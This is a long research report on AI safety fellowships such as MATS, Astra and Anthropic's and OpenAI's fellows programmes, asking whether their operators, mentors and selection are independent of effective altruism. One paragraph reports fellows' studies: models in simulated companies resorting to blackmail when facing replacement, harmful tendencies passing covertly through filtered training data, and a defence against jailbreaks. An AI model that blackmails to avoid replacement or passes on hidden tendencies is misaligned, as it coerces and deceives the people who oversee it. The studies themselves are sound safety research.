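# AI safety fellowships run by labs, governments and universities: do they recruit independently of effective altruism?

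## What the fellowships are and how to tell where one comes from

An AI safety fellowship is a funded, fixed-term placement in which a newcomer does AI safety research under a mentor. AI safety is the study of how to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm, whether through misuse or by acting against their developers' intentions. Most placements last three to six months, but several last only eight to ten weeks.

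The fellowships' terms vary. MATS, a large fellowship based mainly in Berkeley and London, offered its autumn 2026 fellows ten weeks with $5,000 a month to live on, $8,000 a month for computing, and housing, meals and travel. LASR Labs, also in London, pays £15,000 for 13 weeks. Its participants work in teams of three or four, and each team must write and submit a research paper. Constellation's Astra Fellowship, in Berkeley, lasts five months, pays $8,400 a month and includes help finding a job afterwards.

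That help matters because fellowships have become the usual way for researchers to enter the field. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), a review of about three years of writing on hiring in the field, estimates that 2,000 to 2,500 people finish such programmes in 2026 and finds that many programmes accept fewer than 3% of applicants. Completing a fellowship gives newcomers knowledge of the field and some proof of commitment to show employers. MATS has supported over 500 researchers since late 2021 and reports that about 80% of its alumni now work in AI safety or security. Other programmes may do less well, since MATS has more prestige than most. Whoever decides admissions therefore strongly influences who becomes an AI safety researcher.

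Many of those decisions began inside effective altruism (EA), a movement whose adherents use evidence and argument to decide how to do the most good, and often choose their careers and donations on that basis. Some of them concluded that preventing human extinction was among the most valuable things a person could work on, and that advanced AI was one of the likelier causes of extinction. According to Acelas (2025), in *How did the AI Safety talent pipeline come to work so well?*, early writing made the case for the work, a small group then built up skills and organisations from about 2016, and that group was ready to train others when AI drew wide attention after 2022. An EA-founded programme is a fellowship started by people or organisations in the movement, whatever its participants believe.

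### How MATS began, and its relatives

MATS grew out of the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative (SERI), which opened in May 2020 to encourage work on threats to human survival. The Stanford Daily's *Stanford Existential Risk Initiative tackles global threats* (2020) describes it as an alliance between three Stanford units and the local effective altruism community. The two professors in charge, Stephen Luby and Paul Edwards, were already teaching a course on human extinction. Luby said that someone from effective altruism approached them after the course drew unexpected interest. SERI therefore had both academic and effective altruist origins.

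In late 2021 SERI ran a six-week trial of its ML Alignment Theory Scholars programme, or MATS. "Alignment theory" meant working out from first principles, rather than by experiment, how to make AI systems do what people intend. The only mentor was a researcher, Evan Hubinger. To find scholars, the organisers asked the mentors of a Cambridge reading course, AGI Safety Fundamentals, to name promising participants, and then interviewed those participants. The scholars spent ten paid hours a week on Hubinger's reading list, and each wrote a clearer and longer version of an existing piece of research. Hubinger judged the results and decided who went on to two months of original work.

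Warlop and Zhang, who organized the second round of MATS, had run other SERI projects, according to the ARM Fund, which helped pay for that round. MATS is now a nonprofit that runs three cohorts a year and takes applications from anyone.

Five other fellowships share much of this background:

- ERA started as the summer fellowship of the Cambridge Existential Risks Initiative, a project at the University of Cambridge that dates from April 2021. ERA became a separate nonprofit project for the 2023 round, and changed its name partly because the field already had a SERI, a CERI, a CHERI, a BERI and a LERI.
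- Pivotal is the former CHERI, the Swiss member of that family. *Pivotal Research (prev. CHERI)*, an entry on the EA Forum, the movement's discussion site, lists CHERI as a project of Effective Altruism Switzerland. Pivotal Research took its present name in 2024, when it offered a nine-week fellowship in London.
- LASR Labs belongs to Arcadia Impact, which was called London EA Hub until it rebranded and which has supported EA student groups at four London universities.
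- GovAI, the Centre for the Governance of AI, trains people in policy research. Allan Dafoe, then an associate professor at Oxford, founded it in 2018 within the university's Future of Humanity Institute, and GovAI traces its roots further back to a Yale research group of 2016. When GovAI left Oxford in 2021 to become a nonprofit, the Centre for Effective Altruism acted as its temporary fiscal sponsor, meaning that it lent GovAI a legal home. Its *DC Summer Fellowship 2026 Wrap-Up* (2026) covers a cohort that ran from June to August.
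- Astra opened in 2023, when Constellation announced it alongside a programme for visiting researchers. Constellation was then a project of Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation, and ran an office that about 20 organisations shared. Constellation is now an independent nonprofit. Astra's tie to the movement runs mainly through money and shared premises, so its descent is less direct than Pivotal's or LASR's.

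Open Philanthropy (now called Coefficient Giving), a large grant-maker with close ties to effective altruism, supported all six programmes. It paid for SERI's first student projects and the MATS trial, and put about $1 million into the second MATS cohort. It also gave money to GovAI and made grants for the fellowships at ERA, LASR Labs and Pivotal. Open Philanthropy's *Constellation — Coworking Space* (2023) records $3 million for the Berkeley office, where some of the funder's staff worked. This shared funding doesn't show that Open Philanthropy picked the fellows.

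### The other sponsors

A programme's sponsor is the body that pays for it and whose name it carries. Labs, governments and universities now sponsor fellowships alongside the EA-founded programmes, and each could in principle offer a route into AI safety that is separate from effective altruism.

AI companies run the most visible fellowships. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has taken more than 200 fellows since early 2025, and over 65% of them have published work from their placement. It has also opened applications, due by November 22, 2026, for residencies that pay professors, technical founders and senior engineers at a rate of $350,000 to $500,000 a year. OpenAI (2026) announced a pilot fellowship that runs from September 2026 to February 2027. Its fellows get a mentor, a stipend and computing resources, but no access to the company's internal systems.

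Governments have set up AI safety institutes that hire researchers and pay for outside work. The main example is the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI). Its *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* describes a £27 million grant scheme. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the Canadian AI Safety Institute are its counterparts. Universities take interns and postdoctoral researchers at centres such as the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, which the computer scientist Stuart Russell and other academics founded in 2016.

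### Five tests of lineage

A programme's lineage, meaning where it comes from, has five parts, and a programme can be independent in some but not others. A new name alone doesn't show that a programme is a new way into the field.

| Part of lineage | If the programme were independent | If it were not |
|---|---|---|
| Founders and funders | The idea and the money come from bodies outside the movement | EA organisations started the programme or pay for it |
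| Operator | The sponsor's own staff, or a contractor from outside the field, handle applications and support | The body that handles them also runs an EA-founded programme |
| Mentors | Few supervisors also mentor in EA-founded programmes | The same names appear on both lists |
| Selection method | Reviewers judge work that any applicant could submit | Referees, course leaders and earlier mentors influence who advances |
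| Participants | Most fellows arrive with no history in EA groups or EA-founded programmes | Many fellows come from one such programme to the next |

A fellowship's founders and funders are the easiest to check but reveal the least about recruitment, because a company can pay for everything and still have someone else read the applications. The operator, which handles applications, interviews and day-to-day support, therefore needs its own test. OpenAI's announcement, for instance, lists a Constellation address for applicants' questions.

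Mentors matter most when they also choose the fellows. Many fellowships group mentors by research area into streams, and the mentors in each stream pick their own fellows. A researcher who picks for two programmes will probably look for the same things in both. Programmes were already sharing mentors in 2023, when Astra opened and Hubinger, Buck Shlegeris, Ethan Perez and Owain Evans were mentoring both there and in MATS. Funders' staff can be mentors too. Of the 34 strategy and governance mentors whom Constellation lists for Astra, 13 work at Coefficient Giving.

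The selection method is harder to judge from outside, because two programmes can use different application forms and still draw on the same selection network. This network is the people and organisations whose screening, references and introductions affect who gets in. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* notes that Astra and MATS may have different admission criteria, so that a strong candidate for one can fail at the other, and that some rejected candidates receive a recommendation to another programme. Constellation in 2023 and GovAI in 2026 both invited people to refer promising candidates. These practices are common among employers and not improper, but they mean that an applicant whom nobody in the field knows starts with less help, even where the call is open to all.

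The tests can give different results for the same fellowship. Suppose a European country's national standards laboratory starts a six-month fellowship for 20 people. Parliament funds it and the laboratory's own personnel office runs admissions, so the programme is independent in its funders and its operator. Six of its ten mentors also supervise for MATS, so it fails on mentors. Every applicant sits the same anonymous coding test, but each mentor then telephones a referee before choosing among the finalists, which makes the selection method half independent. Fourteen of the 20 fellows have already completed an EA-founded programme.

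The meaning of 14 out of 20 depends on who applied. Suppose there were 1,000 applicants and 100 of them had completed such a programme. Then 14% of that group got in, against 0.7% of everyone else, so the selection strongly favoured them or something more common among them, such as research experience. If 700 of the 1,000 had completed one, 2% of each group got in. In that case the selection favoured neither group, and the imbalance arose earlier, in who heard about the fellowship or thought it worth applying.

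The laboratory's fellowship is financially independent, since public money has replaced a philanthropist's. But it mostly doesn't offer a new way into the field for someone like a physicist who has never met anyone in AI safety. In judging whether a fellowship recruits independently, how it selects people and who takes part should count for more than who founded or funds it.

### What overlap cannot prove

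Attending an EA-founded programme does not make someone an effective altruist. People apply for the stipend, the mentor or the line on a CV, and the programmes recruit widely. LASR Labs has taken engineers with a decade at Google and people with doctorates in chemistry or physics who had never worked directly on AI safety. MATS seeks applicants with backgrounds in national security and US–China relations, among other fields. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* suggests that when a fellowship admits many people who are not "strongly mission-aligned", fewer of them may stay in the field. A count of former MATS fellows in a company's programme therefore shows how many people had that training, and finding out what they believe would require asking them.

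Fellowships may also overlap because the field is small, rather than because of effective altruism. Many junior researchers need supervision, but *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* reports from several sources that experienced researchers who can provide it are scarce. If only a few dozen people can supervise work on a given problem, any two fellowships on that problem will share mentors, whoever founded them. Fellowships may also draw the same fellows, since someone with a 3% chance at each programme will sensibly apply to all of them.

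The two explanations predict some different things. Scarcity can explain shared mentors, but it explains a shared operator less well, because many organisations can process applications. It also doesn't explain a mentor list that leaves out qualified university researchers with no link to the existing programmes. Still, the explanations are hard to separate completely. If Acelas is right about the history, the field's senior researchers are few and know each other well partly because one movement trained many of them.

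## Who runs the Anthropic and OpenAI fellowships

Anthropic sponsors Claude Corps, a fellowship outside AI safety, but CodePath, a nonprofit that teaches computer science to college students, mostly runs it. The fellowship will place 1,000 people early in their careers with American nonprofits for a year. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Corps* (2026), Anthropic supplies an initial $150 million and the overall strategy, while CodePath employs the fellows and leads the activities during the year.

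AI safety fellowships rarely state clearly who runs them. The announcement leads with the sponsor's name, and applicants have to work out the operator from practical details: who owns the site hosting the application form, who sends the emails, who arranges the interviews, and who meets the fellows each week. For both Anthropic's and OpenAI's safety fellowships, many of those details point to Constellation, the Berkeley nonprofit that runs the Astra Fellowship.

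### Anthropic's programme since the pilot

Anthropic announced its Fellows Program in December 2024 as a pilot for 10 to 15 people. The company had completed about a dozen projects with outside collaborators in the previous year. It aimed the pilot mainly at mid-career technical people who wanted to move into safety but were unsure how. Fellows would work full time for six months on a safety question, with an Anthropic researcher as mentor. The company hoped each would finish as first or joint first author of a paper. The first cohort began in March 2025. Its fellows were not Anthropic employees.

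The programme has since taken more than 200 people. Placements now last four months, and the company runs several cohorts a year. The 2026 cohorts had start dates in May, July and late September, and another begins in January 2027. Mentors pitch project ideas, and each fellow chooses one and develops it with the mentor. Most of the work uses open models and public interfaces so that fellows can publish it.

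Some of that work has become well known. In a project on what fellows called subliminal learning, a "teacher" model with a preference for owls generated sequences of numbers, and a "student" model trained only on those numbers came to prefer owls too. Harmful tendencies passed from teacher to student in the same way, even after the researchers filtered the data, but only when both models had the same base. Another group put 16 models into simulated companies and found that some resorted to blackmail when they faced replacement. A third project developed a way to block whole classes of jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safety rules) from only a handful of examples. Anthropic made that method a key part of its own safeguards, so it has a direct interest in how good its fellows are, beyond any wish to help the field.

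For most of 2026, Anthropic offered fellows $3,850 a week in the United States, £2,310 in Britain or C$4,300 in Canada, plus about $15,000 a month for computing. The American stipend comes to roughly $16,700 a month, about twice Astra's, although Astra gives its technical fellows a similar computing budget. For an economics and policy track that starts in January 2027, Anthropic has raised the weekly stipend by 20% in the United States, to $4,615, and by almost 50% in Britain, to £3,440. Anthropic does not sponsor visas, so fellows must already have, or obtain for themselves, the right to work in one of the three countries. Astra supports several kinds of US visa, so some people who are ineligible for Anthropic's programme can still apply to Astra.

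The published results have fallen a little since the first cohort. When Anthropic opened applications for the 2026 cohorts, it reported that over 80% of the first cohort had produced papers and over 40% had joined the company full time. Across all cohorts, over 65% have now published work and over 35% have been hired. The first cohort was a pilot of 10 to 15 people, well under a tenth of the total, so the newer figures mostly describe later cohorts.

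Part of the fall in publication is probably due to timing, since someone who finished in autumn 2026 may still be writing up. The two measures also differ, because a fellow can produce a paper without publishing it. Timing may affect the hiring rate too, but it has fallen less. The company counts offers instead of hires in its job postings. In March 2026 it put the share of fellows with an offer at over 40%, and in April it changed this to between 25% and 50%, which suggests that the share varies a lot between cohorts.

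The number of fellows hired matters more here than the percentage. If the pilot had 15 fellows, 40% of them is six people, whereas at least 70 former fellows would have gone to work at Anthropic if the current rate held for all 200. The fellowship has become a substantial recruitment channel for a leading AI company, so anyone who screens its applicants has some influence over who gets those jobs.

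### A wider purpose from April 2026

Until March 2026 Anthropic described the programme as a way to "accelerate AI safety research and foster research talent". In April Anthropic changed the aim to fostering "AI research and engineering talent", and said that it was expanding the programme across the company because the safety version had succeeded. There were now five tracks:

- AI safety
- AI security
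- machine learning systems and performance
- reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding some of its outputs
- economics and societal impacts

The company also changed its selection criteria. In March it wanted people "motivated by reducing catastrophic risks from advanced AI systems" and eager to move into safety research. In April it still looked for that motivation on the safety track, but applicants in general needed only to want AI to be safe and beneficial for society. Fellows on the reinforcement learning track may build training environments that make Claude more capable in a subject they know well. Other projects on that track concern safety, so the two tracks overlap.

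Built In's careers article *This Anthropic Fellowship Offers $3,850 a Week* describes the fellowship as no longer concentrating only on safety. A former fellow may have spent four months making training software run faster, so counting all Anthropic fellows would overstate how many people entered AI safety through the programme.

The new tracks may also bring in people who have had no contact with the field. In September 2026 the University of Southern California's engineering school advertised all five tracks to its students and specifically mentioned those graduating in December (USC Viterbi, 2026). This ordinary graduate recruitment reaches people who have never used the effective altruism movement's channels, such as the EA Forum, but the advertisement doesn't show how many of those students get in.

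### OpenAI's pilot and its predecessors

OpenAI's fellowship is much younger. The company announced it on April 6, 2026, closed applications on May 3 and promised decisions by July 25. The pilot runs from September 14, 2026 to February 5, 2027. Its subjects include safety evaluation, ethics, robustness, privacy, the oversight of AI agents and severe misuse. OpenAI invited applications from social scientists and specialists in human–computer interaction as well as computer scientists. Each fellow should produce something substantial by the end, such as a paper, a benchmark or a dataset.

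OpenAI's first cohort is still under way. The company does not appear to have published the cohort's size or its members' names, so outsiders cannot yet tell what sort of people it chose or compare their results with those of Anthropic's first cohort.

According to The Next Web's *OpenAI launched a safety fellowship* (2026), OpenAI announced the pilot hours after *The New Yorker* reported that the company had dissolved two of its safety teams. OpenAI had closed its superalignment team, which studied how to control systems more capable than people, in May 2024, and its AGI Readiness team that October. It closed a third, the Mission Alignment team, in February 2026. With fewer people on such teams, OpenAI may have had a practical reason to seek outside help through a fellowship, but that is conjecture.

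OpenAI's earlier programmes for newcomers, which were the Scholars and Fellows programmes that began in 2018 and the Residency that followed them, taught AI research in general. The first to focus on safety came in December 2023, when the company announced $10 million in superalignment grants. These included a one-year, $150,000 fellowship for graduate students, with half the money for living costs and half for computing. The fellowship was closer to a research grant than to a placement with a mentor, and OpenAI dissolved the team behind it five months later.

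Anthropic and OpenAI seem to be the only large developers that run safety fellowships of this kind. Google DeepMind does not appear to run one, but it hires from other organisations' programmes. Constellation lists it among the employers of Astra's first cohort, along with Anthropic, OpenAI and two government institutes.

### What Constellation does for each company

In January 2026, Anthropic told applicants that Constellation, its "official recruiting partner", managed applications and interviews. The link on Anthropic's site led to Constellation's portal, and applicants received replies from a Constellation address. Anthropic used the same arrangement for the security track. Constellation also runs the Berkeley offices where Anthropic and OpenAI fellows can work.

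When the programme widened, Anthropic and Constellation divided the work. By June 2026, according to Anthropic, Constellation was supporting the safety and security fellows, while Anthropic supported those working to improve its models' capabilities. Everyone still applied through one portal, but Anthropic planned to separate the two groups in later rounds.

It has since begun to recruit for several kinds of placement itself:

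| Anthropic placement | Whom it is for | Who takes applications |
|---|---|---|
| Fellows, safety and security tracks | Newcomers to research, whatever their experience | Constellation, as of June 2026 |
| Fellows, capabilities projects | Engineers and researchers | Constellation's portal in June 2026, with a separate route planned |
| Fellows, economics and policy track (January 2027) | People who study AI's economic effects or policy | Anthropic |
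| Conceptual Reasoning Fellowship (January 2027) | Experts in philosophy, law, policy, economics and cognitive science | Anthropic |
| Residency | Professors, technical founders and senior engineers | Anthropic |

Anthropic also sponsors a Conceptual Reasoning Fellowship, which is the same length as its safety fellowship but which it evidently runs without Constellation. Anthropic's *Conceptual Reasoning Fellow* offers $100,000 to $167,000 for four months to people with a doctorate or similar research experience. Candidates apply on the company's own job board, do a take-home exercise and talk to its research team. Those chosen work through an employer of record, a firm that acts as their legal employer.

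The Residency is the more important exception because it aims to bring people into AI safety work. It is a separate way into the field by the operator test. But it is open only to people who have already led ambitious technical work, and its likely mentors include Evan Hubinger, who taught the first MATS scholars. Anthropic also says it built the Residency on its experience with the Fellows Program.

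Constellation still appears to run the fellowships for beginners in safety research. In November 2026, it stated on its staff page that its research programmes team supports the Anthropic, OpenAI and Astra fellows. Anthropic stated in June that Constellation manages applications, before the October 18 deadline for the January cohort. The plan to separate applications might have changed who handled that round, though it would make most sense for Constellation to keep the safety and security side and Anthropic to take over the rest.

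The evidence for OpenAI is less direct, but there is quite a lot of it. Apart from the contact address at Constellation, the most striking evidence is the calendar. Granted AI, a directory of grants, lists the autumn 2026 Astra cohort as running from September 14 to February 5, with applications due on May 3, the same three dates as OpenAI's. Constellation's *Astra Fellowship Strategy and Governance Stream* confirms the deadline and the months. Astra's previous cohort started on January 5, so a fixed season does not explain the match, and two organisations are unlikely to have chosen all three dates independently. Anthropic's cohorts follow a different calendar, so Constellation can evidently work to a sponsor's timetable.

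Constellation also presents the company fellowships as connected with Astra. It lists 11 researchers as Astra's technical mentors and marks three of them, two from OpenAI and one from Anthropic, as taking part through their own companies' fellowships, "run in collaboration with Constellation". The programmes share staff too. Peter Wallich, one of the two people who lead Constellation's research programmes team, provides research management to both Anthropic and Astra fellows, according to his MIT profile. A research manager in such a programme meets fellows regularly and helps them plan their work, while a mentor provides the scientific direction.

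This evidence does not show who reads the applications to OpenAI. The company wrote that "we will review all submissions", but it has not said publicly who manages interviews, as Anthropic has. Constellation helps run the OpenAI fellowship, but its part in choosing the fellows is less certain than in Anthropic's case.

### Who founded Constellation and who works there

Constellation's founders came from AI safety research. One of them, Nate Thomas, trained as a physicist and was its chief executive until he moved into an advisory role, according to The Org's *Nate Thomas*, an entry in a directory of company staff. He had earlier co-founded Redwood Research, the AI safety organisation that first housed Constellation, and led it for two years. The two organisations stayed close. In late 2024 he was running Constellation and chairing Redwood's board, according to Redwood Research's *Nate Thomas*.

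The organisation had trained newcomers before it worked for the companies. *Apply to the Constellation Visiting Researcher Program*, its first call for Astra applicants, says the organisation had helped run Redwood's machine learning bootcamps and a month-long research programme on the internal workings of AI models. A company looking for a contractor that had organised safety fellowships in Berkeley would have had few others to choose from, which may be the whole reason both companies chose the same one.

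Its interim chief executive, Nicole Ross, has a more direct link to effective altruism. She has worked at the Centre for Effective Altruism, Coefficient Giving and GiveWell, a charity evaluator that many in the movement follow.

The picture is more mixed among the staff who deal with fellows. Constellation lists eight people under research programmes, with a few lines about each one's earlier work. Their backgrounds fall into three groups:

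- Three have worked for or trained in programmes with roots in the movement. One built up MATS's London programme and had been an Astra fellow. Another worked for MATS and did research at GovAI and ERA. The third managed research at Pivotal and ERA, after fellowships at GovAI and SERI.
- One trained in medicine, did research in global health to inform philanthropic grants, and collaborated with the Future of Humanity Institute, the Oxford centre where GovAI began.
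- Four mention no organisation from the movement. One spent seven years at Tesla and another led engineering teams at software startups. A third was a management consultant before joining the British civil service and UK AISI. The fourth led organisations that work to reduce the risk of nuclear war, and has mapped existential threats, a subject close to the movement's interests.

Four people, half the team, list no tie to effective altruism in their biographies, and they include both of the team's leaders. The biographies are short and may leave out a student group or an early job, so the number with no tie could be lower than four.

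The three with experience in EA-founded programmes still matter to recruitment because they will know many of the people who run those programmes, and probably many former participants. If a reference arrives from a MATS mentor, someone on the team may be able to judge how much weight it deserves, or phone the mentor. A reference from a chemistry professor they don't know gives them less to go on, even if the professor is a better judge. This difference can arise without anyone preferring effective altruists, and colleagues from Tesla or the civil service would learn the same names after a year or two in the job.

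### Whether a recruiting partner decides anything

One could object that Constellation handles logistics while the company makes the decisions. Large employers often use recruitment firms to schedule interviews but still choose which engineers to hire.

This reply has good support. Anthropic funds its fellowship, its researchers mentor the fellows, and it has hired more than a third of past fellows, so it would be strange for the company to let another organisation make the final choice. Its selection process ends with a research discussion, which would be hard to hold without researchers, and mentors and fellows then have to agree on a project. OpenAI's statement that it reviews all submissions also supports this reading.

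But the final choice is only part of selection. Anthropic lists an application and reference check first, then technical assessments and interviews, and then the research discussion. When only a few per cent of applicants succeed, most rejections happen at the early stages. Suppose 2,000 people apply for 60 places, the operator screens them down to 200, and the company's researchers choose among those. The researchers make every final decision, but the operator has already rejected 1,800 of the 1,940 unsuccessful applicants.

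A difference in pass rates at the screening stage can then carry through to the final cohort even if the researchers choose fairly. Suppose 400 of the 2,000 applicants have been through an EA-founded programme. The screen passes 80 of them (20%) and 120 of the other 1,600 (7.5%). The researchers then take 30% of each group, which gives 24 fellows from the first and 36 from the second. The first group makes up a fifth of the applicants but two-fifths of the fellows. That may be because its members were better prepared, in which case the screen worked as intended, or because the person reading the forms recognised more of their referees. The researchers could not tell which from the 200 names they received.

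The operator might instead screen applicants evenly, and the company's researchers might then favour people they had met. So a link between the operator and effective altruism can't show by itself that the operator causes any overlap between the movement and the people admitted.

Constellation's influence depends on what "managing" applications and interviews involves. Its staff might only send out an automated coding test, forward everyone above a pass mark set by Anthropic, and book rooms, which would leave them very little discretion. Or they might read personal statements, call referees and conduct the first interviews, which would give them a lot of influence over who is selected. Anthropic's wording fits both, and the truth is probably somewhere in between. Reference checks leave more room for discretion than technical tests, and for Astra, Constellation encourages applicants to name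 a referee from its network. It is unknown whether Constellation gives such referees extra weight when handling applications for the companies.

Constellation also differs from an ordinary recruitment firm in having its own aims and its own view about who should work on AI safety. It exists to reduce the risk of catastrophe from AI, and one of its four strategies is finding people and placing them in influential jobs across the field. It runs its own fellowship, which seeks many of the same people and, in autumn 2026, has exactly the same dates as OpenAI's. This overlap may help applicants, if staff who see a good candidate for one programme can point them to another. However, someone whom Constellation underrates could encounter the same organisation when applying to Anthropic's fellowship, OpenAI's and Constellation's own.

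The operator test therefore shows fairly clearly that, as of 2026, neither safety fellowship is independent of the network behind the EA-founded programmes, even though OpenAI and Anthropic pay for them. The conclusion is firmer for Anthropic, which has said publicly that Constellation manages its applications and interviews. It would be stronger if MATS or Pivotal were the operator, because Constellation's tie to the movement is less direct than theirs and half of the team concerned lists no connection.

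Both companies must already hold the data that would settle how far the operator shapes the intake. The most useful would be how many applicants were left after each stage and whether a Constellation employee or a company researcher scored that stage. Anthropic could also give the same information for the economics and policy track, where applications now go straight to the company. If applicants with a history in EA-founded programmes passed the first screen at similar rates on both routes, after allowing for experience and the different subjects, Constellation's role would look mostly administrative.

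## Whether lab fellowships and MATS share mentors

During a placement, fellows deal mostly with their mentors. Anthropic's mentors are largely its own researchers, and more than half of the mentors it names in its postings also mentor at MATS. OpenAI promised its fellows mentors from the company but named none when it announced the programme.

### What mentors decide

Mentors have the most influence over what fellows work on. According to MATS, Anthropic's stream there begins with a pitch session where researchers describe projects they would like to run. Fellows try some out for about a week, submit their preferences, and join a project in the second week. Whoever pitched the project becomes its primary mentor and has the main say on its milestones. Anthropic's own fellows choose their projects in much the same way.

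Some other MATS mentors allow less choice. One, a Google DeepMind researcher, puts fellows into teams of two or three on projects from a fixed list and warns them not to expect to pursue their own ideas. Another proposes about five projects but will consider a good suggestion from a fellow. Either way, a newcomer's first AI safety paper usually starts from a question that a mentor already wanted answered, and that paper may be their best evidence of ability to show an employer.

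Mentors' power over admissions varies more. MATS reviews applications centrally, and streams then add their own tests or interviews. *Summer 2026*, MATS's guide for applicants, compares the process to applying to PhD supervisors. But mentors in the Anthropic stream share a single application, and fellows get a mentor only after they arrive. Anthropic's own programme also matches fellows with mentors after admission. An individual Anthropic mentor therefore probably has less control over who gets in than a MATS mentor who recruits alone, though the group may have just as much.

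A mentor's influence continues after the placement. Fellows in the Anthropic stream often get further funding and supervision to finish their papers. Anthropic, OpenAI and MATS all ask applicants for referees, and a former mentor is an obvious choice. MATS tells applicants that people from this stream often find long-term jobs at places such as Anthropic, Redwood Research and OpenAI, so an Anthropic researcher whom a fellow impresses at MATS may later be a colleague.

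### Nine names on two lists

Anthropic named 15 possible mentors in its posting for the cohorts that began in May and July 2026, for which applications closed on January 12. MATS's *Anthropic*, an undated page about the company's stream, has 11 names. MATS included that stream in its autumn 2026 programme, which ran from September 28 to December 4. Nine people appear on both lists:

| Where the name appears | Mentors |
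|---|---|
| Both lists (9) | Joe Benton, Sam Bowman, Trenton Bricken, Nicholas Carlini, Kyle Fish, Samuel Marks, Ethan Perez, Sara Price, Fabien Roger |
| Anthropic's posting only (6) | Collin Burns, Logan Graham, Jan Leike, Nina Panickssery, Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, Alex Tamkin |
| MATS stream only (2) | Jack Lindsey, Stephen McAleer |

The nine make up 60% of Anthropic's list, so Anthropic's fellowship also offers access to new people, the 40% of its mentors who were not in the MATS stream. The same nine make up 82% of the MATS list, so a MATS applicant could have reached most of the stream's mentors by applying to Anthropic instead.

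The shared mentors are also 53% of the 17 people on either list, a measure of how similar the lists are overall. This is the fairest figure for comparing different pairs of programmes because it accounts for differences in list length. If a fellowship with five mentors shared all of them with a fellowship that had 50, the overlap would be 100% of the shorter list but only 10% of all the names.

These figures don't describe MATS as a whole. The stream consists of Anthropic employees, which partly explains its large overlap with Anthropic's own mentors. Nine people would be less than a tenth of the 100 mentors MATS planned for in summer 2026.

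Other lists support the result fairly well. In a July posting for its safety fellows cohort due to start in late September, Anthropic (2026) named 13 possible mentors. This list is a better comparison for the autumn MATS stream because the two placements began at about the same time. It no longer included Leike and Carlini, which left eight names shared with the MATS stream. Anthropic had also named five possible mentors in a separate security posting in January, of whom only Carlini is in the MATS stream.

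MATS's *Anthropic and OpenAI Megastream* for summer 2026 lists the same 11 people plus Scott Emmons and Milad Nasr. Despite the title, all 13 now work at Anthropic, though McAleer and Nasr used to work at OpenAI.

| Anthropic's list | MATS's list | Names on both | Share of Anthropic's list | Share of MATS's list | Share of all names |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety, January (15) | Anthropic stream (11) | 9 | 60% | 82% | 53% |
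| Safety, July (13) | Anthropic stream (11) | 8 | 62% | 73% | 50% |
| Safety, January (15) | Joint stream (13) | 9 | 60% | 69% | 47% |
| Safety and security, January (19) | Anthropic stream (11) | 9 | 47% | 82% | 43% |

About half of Anthropic's named mentors are shared with MATS, or about three-fifths if the security fellowship is excluded. The security fellowship shares only one of its five named mentors, so it looks much more separate from MATS, although five is a small sample.

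Nine shared names is more than chance would likely produce. If each programme had picked its mentors at random from 100 Anthropic safety researchers, the expected number of shared names would be 15 × 11 ÷ 100, or between one and two. The expected number would be nine only if the company had about 18 safety researchers, and it has hired at least 70 former fellows alone. So the same people tend to mentor in both programmes, perhaps because they enjoy it, because their teams have suitable projects, or because their names attract applicants.

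Anthropic's mentor lists are incomplete. The company presents them as examples, and several mentors credited in its descriptions of past projects are not among the 15. If Anthropic and MATS both advertise their best-known researchers, the overlap among all their mentors could be smaller than 60%.

However, some of the missing names would increase the overlap. Lindsey, who is in the MATS stream but not on Anthropic's list, has mentored Anthropic fellows. Panickssery, who is on Anthropic's list but not in the stream, has mentored several MATS cohorts. If past mentoring counts, 11 of the 17 people are connected with both programmes. Owain Evans, who mentored at both MATS and Astra in 2023, also helped supervise the Anthropic fellows who studied subliminal learning.

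Counting names also gives every mentor equal weight, though some work with many more fellows than others. Neel Nanda, who studies the inner workings of AI models, has worked with about 60 MATS fellows, almost a tenth of all participants. The share of Anthropic's fellows whose supervisor also mentors at MATS would be a better measure, but calculating it would require knowing who supervised each fellow.

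### MATS mentoring came before Anthropic's programme

Anthropic's researchers were mentoring at MATS well before the company had a fellowship. Evan Hubinger began mentoring there before he joined Anthropic. He was the only mentor in the 2021 trial, and he was still at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the oldest AI safety nonprofits, when he took MATS fellows in summer 2022. MATS's *Advance your career in AI alignment & security*, which includes short accounts by former fellows, places him at Anthropic for the following winter's cohort.

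Some of Hubinger's fellows later joined him at Anthropic. Johannes Treutlein, from the summer 2022 cohort, recalls that MATS "worked as a matchmaker" between him and Hubinger. He started a doctorate at the Center for Human-Compatible AI and has worked at Anthropic since 2024. Panickssery was Hubinger's fellow in summer 2023, joined Anthropic afterwards, and was on the company's first list of possible mentors for its own fellows in December 2024.

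MATS chose these accounts to advertise itself, so they can't show how often this happens. Two of Hubinger's other fellows went elsewhere. Marius Hobbhahn runs Apollo Research and Jesse Hoogland runs Timaeus, both AI safety research organisations.

Joint research had also begun by October 2023, when Mrinank Sharma, Meg Tong and colleagues published *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, about AI assistants that tell users what they want to hear. MATS counts the paper among its fellows' work and credits Tong as the fellow. Several of Tong's co-authors have since appeared as mentors. Perez and Bowman are on both of the 2026 lists above, Sharma was on Anthropic's list in 2024, and Newton Cheng was on the January security posting. Another, Tomek Korbak, is now in OpenAI's stream at MATS.

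Anthropic's fellowship came 14 months after that paper. In the announcement, the company said that working with outsiders, even those new to the field, had sped up its safety research, and that several of its staff had started as outside collaborators. It named 14 possible mentors, at least seven of whom have mentored at MATS: Benton, Fish, Hubinger, Marks, Panickssery, Perez and Roger. Some of the seven may have begun only after the announcement.

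Anthropic marked 12 papers in the announcement as products of these earlier collaborations. Their subjects range from supervising very capable models to whether AI systems might have welfare. Anthropic didn't say which papers came through MATS, and some may not have. The sycophancy paper, which involved a MATS fellow, is not among the 12.

Outsiders had at least two other routes, Astra and a university. Henry Sleight, who later joined Constellation's staff, was an Astra fellow under Perez, and Constellation says his work there covered jailbreaks and introspection in AI models. Both subjects appear among the 12 papers, so some of these may have come out of Astra. Korbak, who did his doctorate at the University of Sussex, was a visiting researcher at New York University, working with Perez and Bowman. Bowman is still on leave from an associate professorship there.

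So MATS was one of several places where Anthropic's researchers met newcomers before the company started its own programme. The fellowship added a budget and a public application form to these informal arrangements. How much the fellowship grew out of MATS depends on how many of the dozen collaborations began there. Anthropic or the papers' authors could supply that number.

### OpenAI's mentors

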